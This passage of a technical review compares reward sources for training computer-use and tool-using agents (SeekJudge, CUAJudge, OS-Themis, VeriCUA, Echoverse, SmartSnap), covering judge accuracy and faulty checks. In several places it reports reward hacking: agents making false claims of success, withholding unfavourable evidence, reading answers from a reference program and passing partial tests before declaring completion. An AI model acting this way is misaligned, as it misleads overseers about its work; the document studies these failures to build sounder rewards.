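They argue against rewarding content alone because, in the runs from before training, the judge often approved the content even though the agent had mishandled the records. The judge approved 94% of those runs, so a reward that only passed or failed the content would be expected to pass all eight runs in at least 60% of groups, and the agent would learn nothing from those groups. In the remaining groups, the reward would not discourage an improper change to the student's profile.

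This is a good argument against rewarding only the quality of the teaching, but a weaker one against trajectory-only judges in general, because the content judge wasn't asked whether the agent had followed the rules for changing records. A trajectory-only judge given those rules might have detected an unrequested event, since the call that logged it is part of the trajectory.

### Where the two studies agree

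In both studies, the reward that clearly worked combined a program that read the stored records with a language model's judgment. Only AWM's experiment tested whether both are needed, and neither the trajectory-only judge nor code alone consistently improved on the untrained models. In the tutoring study, training with the combined reward reduced one kind of failure from 63 runs to one, even though the agent's written work was already good.

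Both rewards also give partial credit. Wang, Su and colleagues say this kept the scores within each group varied from the first update. Some of the benefit in both studies may therefore come from distinguishing between incomplete runs, as well as from the database evidence.

The two studies differ on whether the judge or the program should determine the final reward, and neither trained agents both ways on the same tasks.

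## Training experiments with computer-use agents

For agents that use database-backed tools, the rewards that worked best drew on the stored records. The evidence is more mixed for agents that work through a screen. In the strongest contrary result, agents trained with a judge that read only the trajectory did better on new tasks than agents trained with the benchmark's own rule-based checks.

### What a screenshot adds

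A booking tool may return only "ok", but an airline's website shows the flight, the date and the price. The agent chooses where to click, but the application generates the page, so a trajectory-only judge that reads screenshots has, at every step, evidence that the agent didn't write. It can detect that the page still shows the wrong date, or that the return flight is no longer listed, even if the agent's final message mentions neither problem.

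The identical-input argument still holds when two different states produce the same screenshots, but it applies to fewer pairs of runs because a full page usually shows more of the state than a one-word reply.

The agent can also leave the booking page before the site confirms the change. Judges don't always use the screenshots they have, and in the audit by Sun and colleagues, they relied heavily on the agent's own text.

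### How SeekJudge finds the decisive screenshot

Wan and colleagues had found that a judge reads a decisive screenshot less accurately when other screenshots from the run accompany it. Their own judge, SeekJudge, therefore separates finding the evidence from reading it. One model with 9 billion parameters (9B) plays four roles:

1. After each action, the Condense role compares the screenshots before and after it and writes a few lines about what changed.
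2. The Ground role works out which button or field the agent clicked, because the raw action is only a pair of coordinates.
3. The Seek role reads these notes as a timeline. It either reaches a conclusion or picks one screenshot and asks a question about it, for up to eight rounds.
4. The Analyze role receives only that question and that screenshot, and returns the answer as text.

For the airline customer, the timeline might record that a confirmation page appeared after step 12, and the Seek role could query which date the page shows. But nothing directs the search to the cancelled return flight if the notes leave it out.

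SeekJudge then scores the run from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, such as how much of the goal the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of failure is. A small statistical model combines five of these into a score *S*<sub>i</sub> for run *i*. It ignores the other two because they describe the task, which is the same for every run in a GRPO group. Each of the run's *N*<sub>i</sub> steps also gets a score *s*<sub>i,k</sub> between −0.15 and +0.15. The reward is

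$$R_i = S_i + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} s_{i,k}$$

A step earns +0.15 for completing part of the goal and −0.15 for falsely claiming completion. Because the formula averages over the steps, a false claim at the end of a 15-step run lowers the reward by only 0.02. Most of the protection against false claims of success therefore has to come from *S*<sub>i</sub>.

The Condense and Ground roles can run while the environment carries out the agent's next actions. This overlap cut the overhead, mostly waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

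### SeekJudge against the benchmark's own checks

Wan and colleagues trained two open models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on three parts of OSWorld: the Chrome browser, the slide editor Impress, and operating-system tasks. They trained a separate agent for each part and changed only the reward. They measured every agent's success with OSWorld's rule-based checks. The table gives averages over the three parts, in percent.

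| Reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, test tasks | Qwen, training tasks | Qwen, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 46.55 | 22.91 | 56.15 | 30.15 |
| CUAJudge | 37.72 | 24.50 | 45.49 | 25.11 |
| OS-Themis | 17.56 | 22.53 | 42.76 | 25.63 |
| SeekJudge | 38.86 | 27.99 | 48.91 | 31.63 |

On the test tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge scored higher than those trained with the rule-based reward, by 5.1 points for UI-TARS and 1.5 for Qwen. They were ahead in five of the six combinations of model and task type. The test used the same kind of check as the rule-based reward, which should have favoured agents trained with that reward. With Qwen, agents trained with the other two trajectory-only judges scored about 5 points below those trained with the rule-based reward, so the result supports SeekJudge rather than trajectory-only judges in general.

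Given the standard deviation of about 2.0 points between repeated training runs, the average lead of 3.3 points over six pairs of agents has a standard error of

$$2.0 \times \sqrt{2/6} \approx 1.15$$

For each model alone, with three pairs, the standard error of the lead is about 1.6 points. The lead with UI-TARS is three times that size, but the lead with Qwen could easily be due to chance. The standard deviation is estimated from only three pairs of repeated runs. With that uncertainty included, a 95% interval for the average lead is about −0.4 to 7 points.

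Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the noise may be even larger. Wan and colleagues added each step's score to that step's reward. On the operating-system tasks, only 12 of which are in the test set, this lowered test success by 10.0 points for UI-TARS and raised it by 10.3 points for Qwen.

### Why the rules may have done worse on new tasks

Each agent trained on 12 to 24 tasks. Training ran for 75 updates of eight tasks each, so each task came up about 25 to 50 times, with eight attempts each time. The rule-based reward produced the highest success on these training tasks, more than 7 points above SeekJudge, but lower success on the test tasks. This is consistent with the agent having learned the particular tasks rather than general skills. With thousands of training tasks, the rule-based reward's disadvantage on the test tasks might shrink or disappear.

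The test figures are also averages over five checkpoints, which favours rewards that improve the agent early in training. Success with the rule-based reward was still rising steadily, although SeekJudge was ahead at all five checkpoints.

The form of the reward differed too, because SeekJudge gives partial credit while the rules only pass or fail a run. Wan and colleagues tested the effect of this with UI-TARS on Impress:

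| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| Rule-based, pass or fail | 30.43% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.94% |
| SeekJudge, graded | 33.62% |
| SeekJudge, graded, with step scores | 38.84% |

SeekJudge led by 5.5 points even when it gave only a pass or a fail, so partial credit may not be the main reason for its lead. But the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which makes both this lead and the effect of partial credit uncertain.

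SeekJudge's reward also depended on rule-based checks. Wan and colleagues fitted the model that calculates *S*<sub>i</sub> on about 1,000 runs by the untrained agents, with success labels from OSWorld's checks. When trained with a version fitted without these runs, UI-TARS still scored 36.52% on Impress, 6.1 points higher than with the rule-based reward. Even that version learned partly from a benchmark whose labels come from rule-based checks, so a developer without such checks would need another source of labels.

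SeekJudge was harder to exploit than CUAJudge during training. The Qwen agents' pass rate rose by 13.7 points when graded by SeekJudge and by 9.5 when graded by the rules, a gap of 4.2 points. Under CUAJudge, the gap was 25.0 points. Because the rules also make mistakes, some of the gap may reflect real improvement.

### CUAJudge and OS-Themis in their designers' experiments

CUAJudge did much better in the paper that introduced it. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it agreed with people on 93% of verdicts. WebJudge selects the screenshots relevant to a task's requirements. CUAJudge extends it by also comparing the initial and final states and citing screenshots and actions for each requirement. Xue, Liao and colleagues used CUAJudge to train agents in six applications, ranging from a slide editor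 to an astronomy program. Success, measured by the benchmarks' rules, rose by 3 to 29 points.

In that experiment, a language model wrote new practice tasks after each round, harder or easier depending on how well the agent had done. The gains therefore reflect the changing tasks as well as the judge. Changing the tasks, rather than repeating the same few as Wan and colleagues did, may also have made it harder for the agent to settle on behaviour that CUAJudge wrongly accepts.

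In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide a run into milestones, such as opening the camera and then taking the photo. One model checks each milestone against the screenshots before and after the relevant action, a second looks for failures the first may have missed, and a third gives the verdict. They favoured precision over recall because they consider false positives especially harmful in training. Adding the second model raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%.

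They compared OS-Themis with two other judges by training agents on 96 phone tasks and testing them on the benchmark AndroidWorld:

| Reward | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent, a trained judge | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI, 235B model | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, 8B model | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, 235B model | 51.3% | 54.7% |

With 1,024 training tasks, the 4B agent reached 55.6%. The judge's size affected the trained agents less than it affected the judge's accuracy. The 235B judge was correct on 88.0% of recorded runs and the 8B judge on 79.3%, but the agents trained with them differed by only 0.4 and 1.3 points. Li and colleagues didn't train an agent with AndroidWorld's own checks, so their gains don't conflict with the finding that OS-Themis did worse than rules on OSWorld.

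*ZeroGUI* (2025) describes a simpler reward. A vision-language model receives the task and all the screenshots but none of the agent's text, so a confident closing message can't affect its verdict. The model judges the run several times, and the run earns a reward only if every verdict is a pass. If the model wrongly passed a failed run 40% of the time and its verdicts were independent, four verdicts would all be passes only 2.6% of the time. But a successful run that the model recognised 90% of the time would then earn the reward only 66% of the time. Repeating the judgment also doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake each time.

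### Agents trained with VeriCUA's rewards

Wang and colleagues trained a 4B agent on 206 single-application OSWorld tasks, using rewards from VeriCUA, their judge that can probe the live desktop. They held out 74 tasks that require several applications. They trained other agents on the same tasks with the same settings, but with rewards from ZeroGUI or from a VeriCUA judge that had only instructions. The table gives Pass@4, which counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, and the number of tasks each percentage implies.

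| Reward | Pass@4, all tasks | Training tasks solved (of 206) | Held-out tasks solved (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 43.93% | 110 | 13 |
| ZeroGUI | 45.36% | 112 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, judge with instructions only | 45.71% | 113 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, trained judge | 47.14% | 115 | 17 |

The agent rewarded by the trained judge did best on both sets of tasks, but it solved only five more tasks than ZeroGUI's agent, including two more held-out tasks. Each reward was tested in only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

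These results also don't measure the value of access to the environment. The trained judge tried to use the probe in only 4.28% of cases during the agent's training, so it based nearly all its rewards on the record of the run alone. The judge that was given only instructions probed slightly more often, in 5.70% of cases, and its agent did worse. Most of any advantage the trained judge had must therefore have come from reading the record better or choosing better checks. The judge's own training had used the outcomes of OSWorld's checks, so its rewards, like SeekJudge's, weren't independent of the rules.

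In the training logs, the trained judge missed fewer successes than the other VeriCUA judge but still rewarded many runs that failed OSWorld's checks. Its false-negative rate was 4.6%, compared with 10.0% for the other judge, and it agreed with the checks on 81.4% of verdicts, compared with 77.8%. Of the 18.6% of verdicts that disagreed with the checks, at most 4.6 percentage points were false negatives and 0.4 points were unresolved, so at least 13 in every 100 runs were rewarded although the checks counted them as failures.

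### A verdict from the database and a score for every step

For *Echoverse*, a Microsoft project, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues built artificial web applications, including a bank and a code-hosting site, whose databases a program can read. When a task requires changing data, GPT-4.1 compares the changes between the initial and final databases with a reference change. When a task asks a question, GPT-4.1 compares the agent's answer with one taken from the database. GPT-4.1 is not given the trajectory, so an agent's claim of success has no effect unless the answer or the stored records support it.

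This verifier ignores changes beyond those the task requires. It would pass an agent that marks an email as read and also stars it, which seems reasonable, but it could also pass an agent that moves a booking and also cancels the return flight.

A verdict at the end says little about which of up to 50 actions helped. During training, a second judge therefore compares consecutive screenshots and gives each step 1 if the action had a useful effect and 0 if it didn't. Its instructions tell it to disregard the agent's account. The training program adds this score to the verdict for the whole run, then subtracts the average over all steps of all eight attempts at the task:

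$$A_{\text{step}} = (R_{\text{run}} + R_{\text{step}}) - \mathrm{mean}(R_{\text{run}} + R_{\text{step}})$$

Suppose there are only two attempts of ten steps each, one that succeeds with eight useful steps and one that fails with five. Ignoring a small penalty for stopping with the wrong result, the average reward per step is 1.15. A useful step has an advantage of +0.85 in the successful run and −0.15 in the failed one. A useless step has an advantage of −0.15 in the successful run and −1.15 in the failed one. Basic GRPO would reinforce all ten steps of the successful run equally.

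The agent was a 9B model already trained to imitate successful runs by GPT-5.4. Reinforcement learning used 353 tasks in five applications, chosen because the agent had solved each task in one, two or three of four attempts. If it always or never solved a task, every attempt would probably have received the same verdict. After 50 updates, its score on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, a gain equivalent to 11 or 12 tasks.

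Only the database verifier scored this test, so higher scores from the step judge can't explain the gain. But Pandya and colleagues compare the trained agent only with the same agent before reinforcement learning. The result shows that the two-part reward can train an agent, but not whether the database verdict was necessary or how much the step scores added.

Pandya and colleagues argue that judges of live websites are unsuitable for training rewards because they accept agents' confident claims about actions that never took effect. The results with CUAJudge fit this concern, but those with SeekJudge suggest that a judge that examines screenshots more carefully can provide a useful reward. Pandya and colleagues also use screenshots to score steps, but they cancel the final step's score whenever the verifier finds that the run failed.

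### Agents that collect their own proof

If an agent loses its reward when a check exposes a failure, it has a reason not to check. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes proof of success a condition of the reward. After finishing the task, the agent submits a few numbered steps from its run as evidence. Each step contains an action and the environment's response, so the agent selects its evidence from the record rather than writing it. If the record contains no good proof, the agent can take further actions to produce some. For example, after installing a browser extension, it can look for the new icon in the toolbar.

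The judge, DeepSeek-R1, sees only the task, the agent's final message and this evidence. It is told to assume that anything not shown didn't happen. The agent earns 0.2 for relevant evidence, even if the evidence proves that it failed, and another 0.8 if at least two of three evaluations confirm that it succeeded.

Selecting evidence also lets an agent hide mistakes. An agent changing an airline booking could submit the page showing the new Saturday flight and leave out the page showing the cancelled return. A judge that read the whole trajectory might catch this, but SmartSnap's judge would have to treat the return flight as relevant and reject the run for lack of proof about it.

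Cai and colleagues trained four models on 726 phone tasks and tested them on 138 others from AndroidLab, another phone benchmark. They first trained the models to imitate runs in which larger models had completed tasks and submitted evidence.

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.07% | 23.91% | 31.15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.32% | 30.15% | 30.43% |
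| Qwen3 8B | 10.14% | 26.81% | 36.23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.12% | 28.98% | 34.78% |

The paper's headline gain of 26 points combines the gains from imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement in every model, and reinforcement learning added between 0.3 and 9.4 points. No agent was trained with a judge that read the complete trajectory, so the experiment can't show whether collecting proof improved the reward.

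The results also provide less evidence about using screenshots than about the general idea, because the agents and the judge received the screen's contents as structured text. Another language model, GLM4, scored the final test from the agents' trajectories. If GLM4 missed the same kinds of failure as DeepSeek-R1, the success rates would be too high.

### Why the rewards can't yet be ranked

The experiments answer different questions because they compare different things:

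| Reward | Compared with | Final test | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | Rules, CUAJudge, OS-Themis | 58 OSWorld tasks | Rules |
| CUAJudge, with changing tasks | Agent before training | Six applications | Rules |
| OS-Themis | ZeroGUI, SEAgent, untrained agent | AndroidWorld | Rules |
| VeriCUA | ZeroGUI, judge with instructions only, untrained agent | 280 OSWorld tasks, 206 of them used in training | Rules |
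| Echoverse | Agent before reinforcement learning | 125 tasks in its own applications | Database verifier |
| SmartSnap | Agent before training and after imitation | 138 AndroidLab tasks | Language model |

Only the SeekJudge experiment compares a judge with the benchmark's own checks. SeekJudge and VeriCUA both use OSWorld, but their scores aren't comparable. Wan and colleagues trained separate agents for each task type, with at most 15 steps per run, and report average success over several checkpoints. Wang and colleagues trained one smaller agent with up to 30 steps and report whether it succeeded at least once in four attempts.

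ZeroGUI appears in two of the comparisons, but OS-Themis and VeriCUA can't be ranked by how far each exceeds it, because the name covers different rewards. The original used a 32B model that received every screenshot. Li and colleagues used a 235B model that received only the last two. The VeriCUA work tested ZeroGUI as a judge with a 4B model and a majority vote, and its agents also started from different models and practised on different tasks.

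A shared test would train copies of one agent on the same large set of tasks, each with rewards from a different source: a rule, a trajectory-only judge, a judge that can probe, or a state-grounded judge. People would need to check a sample of the final results, because scoring only by rules can't reveal cases where a judge was right and the rule was wrong. Detecting a 3-point difference between two rewards with 80% power would take about seven training runs of each, assuming the standard deviation of 2.0 points that Wan and colleagues measured.

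## Where checks on state give wrong rewards

Most of the training experiments used a program's check to decide which reward had produced the better agent. Such a program can read the stored records correctly and still return the wrong verdict if it was written to read the wrong records or expect the wrong contents. The environment can also be broken. Such mistakes may partly explain why code alone was a weak reward in Agent World Model (AWM).

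### Correct work that fails the check

In the AWM run where an agent tried to create a routine, the environment malfunctioned during the request and the database did not change. A strict check would have failed the run, but the judge accepted it. Wang and colleagues describe the run as an idempotent success, meaning that the request repeated something already in effect and so changed nothing.

The judge was right only if the routine was in the database. If the app had stored it from the start, a strict check would have been wrong to look for a change instead of the routine itself. If the app never stored it, the empty diff correctly indicated failure, and the judge rewarded a failed run. Checking only the final database can also give a wrong reward, because the agent that added a session to a duplicate event would have passed.

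Checks on an agent's answer can reject a correct answer because of its wording. A task in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, and the check rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name on its own. In the audit by Lù and colleagues, the rule-based checks of five web benchmarks had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. Some of these checks inspect a page's contents and others compare the agent's answer or the final web address, so the figures cover more than checks on stored records.

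The errors also affected some agents much more than others. The table gives success rates on WebArena according to the experts, the benchmark's checks, and a GPT-4o judge that read the record of each run.

| Agent | Experts | Rule-based checks | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

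The checks put Claude 3.7 Sonnet 24 points below the experts' figure but Qwen2.5-VL only 4 points below. As a result, they ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts found GPT-4o clearly better. The judge also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, and it overestimated all four agents.

These figures also give a rough idea of how the two would compare as rewards. If a share *s* of runs succeed, a share *q* pass, and a share *P* of the passed runs are real successes, the recall *t* and the false-positive rate *a* are

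$$t = \frac{Pq}{s}, \qquad a = \frac{(1-P)\,q}{1-s}$$

Averaged over the four agents, the checks have *t* ≈ 0.54 and *a* ≈ 0.09, and the judge has *t* ≈ 0.89 and *a* ≈ 0.23. The gap *t* − *a* is about 0.45 for the checks and 0.66 for the judge, so if all the errors were random, the judge would give the stronger learning signal despite its lower precision. But the judge's false positives depend partly on what the agent claims, so training can make them more common. By contrast, an agent can adapt to a check that rejects full sentences by giving shorter answers, which does little harm.

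Some checks wrongly fail runs in ways that would teach the agent to do something unsafe. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line task in which the agent had to make a web server listen on 127.0.0.1:8080, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. The agent wrote exactly that address into the configuration file, but the check failed the run because it searched for a line with the port number alone. In this server software, that line opens the port on all of the machine's network addresses. Training with this check would push the agent towards ignoring the instruction and exposing the server.

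Wan and colleagues measured how often the rule is wrong when it disagrees with a strong judge. They ran Codex as the judge on about 1,000 recorded runs from a benchmark labelled by rules, and Codex disagreed with the rule on 71. A person reviewed those 71 runs without knowing which verdict came from which source, and sided with Codex on 48 (68%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 77%) and with the rule on 23.

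If the reviewer was right, the rule was wrong in at least 5% of the runs. The re-check can't reveal cases where Codex and the rule made the same mistake, and the counts don't separate false positives from false negatives. A reviewer who works from recorded screenshots also misses the same things as the judge, as the OSReward labellers did, and may agree with Codex when the rule is right.

### Improper or unfinished work that passes

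A check on the final state doesn't show how the agent got there. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues (2026) on tau-bench, whose reward depends on the final database. They found that 27% to 78% of the runs that earned the reward violated the required procedure, and they call these runs "corrupt successes". Some agents skipped a policy check, some invented communications, and some followed the wrong procedure but happened to reach the right result.

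Their method relies partly on language-model judges, so the percentages may include some of the judges' mistakes. Such runs can still earn a reward. For example, an agent at Mohammadi's support desk could skip the eligibility check but refund the right amount, and GRPO would give that run the same advantage as a careful one. If the next customer isn't eligible, an agent with this habit will issue an improper refund.

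An agent can also earn credit for doing nothing. Mohammadi cites an audit of agent benchmarks by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that state checks on tau-bench credit runs that return nothing. This can happen when the correct outcome is an unchanged database. If a customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid, an agent that explains the refusal and an agent that never replies both leave the expected records. The diff is empty, as it was in the routine case, but here comparing records gives a false positive rather than a false negative.

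In command-line tasks, many checks test only part of what the instruction requires. In one task from TMax, a large collection of artificial training environments, the agent must repair the settings of several services and write a script that builds a report from them. The check looks for text such as "LISTEN_PORT=9001" anywhere in a settings file, so it would pass a file that still contains a conflicting old value. It compares the finished report with the expected lines but never runs the script. An agent could type the report by hand, leave a broken script, and receive the full reward.

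Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 audit the TMax environments by reading each task's instruction, set-up files and checking code. It classified 35.8% as free of defects and 40.4% as having a check that an agent could pass without solving the task. The defect-free share was lower in two other collections, at 10.1% for TermiGen and 3.3% for TerminalTraj.

Claude Opus 4.8 then classified 120 of the TMax environments without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. It found a defect in 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called defective, but agreed that an environment was sound in only 6 of the other 15 cases. The two models often named different defects, and gave the same detailed label in only 22.5% of cases. The audit is therefore more reliable for identifying environments to discard than for certifying the rest, and the share of sound environments may be lower than 35.8%.

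Because GPT-5.4 read the environments without running them, these percentages show how many checks an agent could cheat, not how often agents do so. At least one agent did take such a shortcut. Its task was to recover a matrix of nine numbers from a voice recording and write a program that applies the matrix. The environment also contained the reference program that the check compared the agent's results against. The agent read the numbers from that program instead of recovering them from the recording.

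### What defective checks do to training

Yao and colleagues removed the environments that GPT-5.4 had flagged, and then those whose tasks GPT-5.4 couldn't solve in two attempts. About 3,500 of 14,399 remained. They trained four models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on this smaller set and compared them with published results for the same models trained on the full collection. With the smaller set, the average gain from reinforcement learning was 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

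Bad checks probably account for part of this difference, but the filter also removed the hardest tasks. Removing tasks that the agent always fails saves training time even when their checks are sound. The two sets of models also differed in some technical settings.

An earlier experiment with unfiltered TermiGen environments shows how rewards can rise while the agent gets worse. The reward gave partial credit:

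$$R = 0.5 \times \text{share of tests passed} + 0.5 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{all tests passed}]$$

A run that passes three of four tests earns 0.375, and one that passes all four earns 1. Before reinforcement learning, the agent had learned to imitate a narrow range of examples. During reinforcement learning, its rewards rose and it improved on held-out tasks from the same collection, but its scores on outside benchmarks fell and its responses became shorter. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agent had mainly learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished.

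On this reading, partial credit did more harm than the weak tests did. If so, partial credit is less clearly an advantage than it seemed in AWM and the tutoring study, where it helped to distinguish between incomplete runs. The agent's starting point also mattered, since one that had first imitated a wider range of examples improved on the outside benchmarks with the same environments and reward. Yao and colleagues suggest that an agent able to solve the tasks has less need for shortcuts.

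### Broken environments and outdated answers

Sometimes the environment prevents the agent from finishing its task, so no verdict on its work would be fair. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of the sampled AWM environments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them in 83%. GPT-5.1 estimated that bugs made 14% of the tasks impossible, and Claude estimated 11.5%. Wang and colleagues inspected the bugs by hand and attributed 44% to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values. Another 14% came from operations that broke the database's rules, for example by adding a second record where only one may exist.

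Environment errors ended about 4% of training runs, mostly after particular actions by the agent. This low rate is consistent with the bug counts, since a bug may affect only one of an environment's roughly 35 tools. But a tool can store the wrong value without producing an error, so bugs may do more harm than the 4% figure reflects.

When a task is impossible and all 16 runs score 0, the runs are wasted but don't push the agent in the wrong direction. If 14% of tasks were like this, each AWM update would waste about nine of its 64 tasks. A bug that affects only some attempts is worse. If one valid way of finding a reservation crashes the server and another doesn't, training teaches the agent to avoid the first, even though it would work without the bug.

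Impossible tasks can also be mistaken for hard ones. The three AWM agents never solved 23.7% to 28.2% of their training tasks, and Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. If the estimates of impossible tasks also hold for the training set, roughly half of the unsolved tasks could be impossible.

Established benchmarks have had faulty checks as well. Wang and colleagues point out that WebArena, tau2-bench and SWE-Bench all needed later revisions to correct misjudged runs. OSWorld's developers fixed its checks after users reported errors, according to Wan and colleagues. Those benchmarks have many users who examine individual failures. A collection of thousands of generated training environments has no comparable group of users to report errors, so they can go unnoticed.

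Even a correct check can become wrong later. Wan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a company's chief executive. Once the company appoints a new one, the check rejects an agent that looks up the current name and accepts one that gives the old name. Training with such checks would reward agents for answering from memory instead of searching. Software updates can also break checks. Many desktop checks read a setting from an application's internal files, and if a new version stores that setting elsewhere, the check may fail every run.

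### Which errors more evidence can correct

A judge that reads the trajectory can correct a check that is too strict about form. It can recognise Acadia National Park in a sentence, and distinguish an agent that politely refused a refund from one that said nothing. It can also spot an agent that opened the reference program, because the trajectory includes that action. It needs both the trajectory and the desk's written procedure to catch a skipped eligibility check. Given both, the step-checking judge in Mohammadi's test caught every skipped one.

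Letting a judge turn a failed check into a pass is riskier than letting it turn a pass into a failure. The agent writes part of the trajectory, so it has a reason to make false claims if the judge can overrule failures. A judge that can only overrule passes doesn't create that incentive, although it may reject good work. In the routine case, the developer could let the judge overrule the failure only if a further query finds the requested routine in the final database, so the agent couldn't earn a pass by describing a routine that doesn't exist.

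A wider diff helps when the check covered too few records. If the developer compares the whole settings file, the judge can see the old port number next to the new one. But a wider diff doesn't help in the routine case, where nothing changed, or with the refund, where the final records are the same whether or not the agent checked eligibility. To catch procedural errors, the developer needs the log of tool calls or a system that records each lookup.

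Fixing the remaining errors requires a better definition of the task. For the web server, the check could try to connect from the same machine and from another one, instead of searching for a particular line of text. For the report, it could change a setting, rerun the agent's script and test whether the new report is correct. Such tests measure the behaviour the user wanted and accept any solution that produces it.

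Some instructions also leave open what counts as success. One TMax task asks for an archiving program written in C that uses particular system functions, but the check examines only the running program's name and its results. That check is too weak if the user cares about the language, but if the user wants only the results, a judge that enforces the instruction would reject useful work. Neither the trajectory nor a complete copy of the final state shows which the user wants, so whoever wrote the task has to decide.
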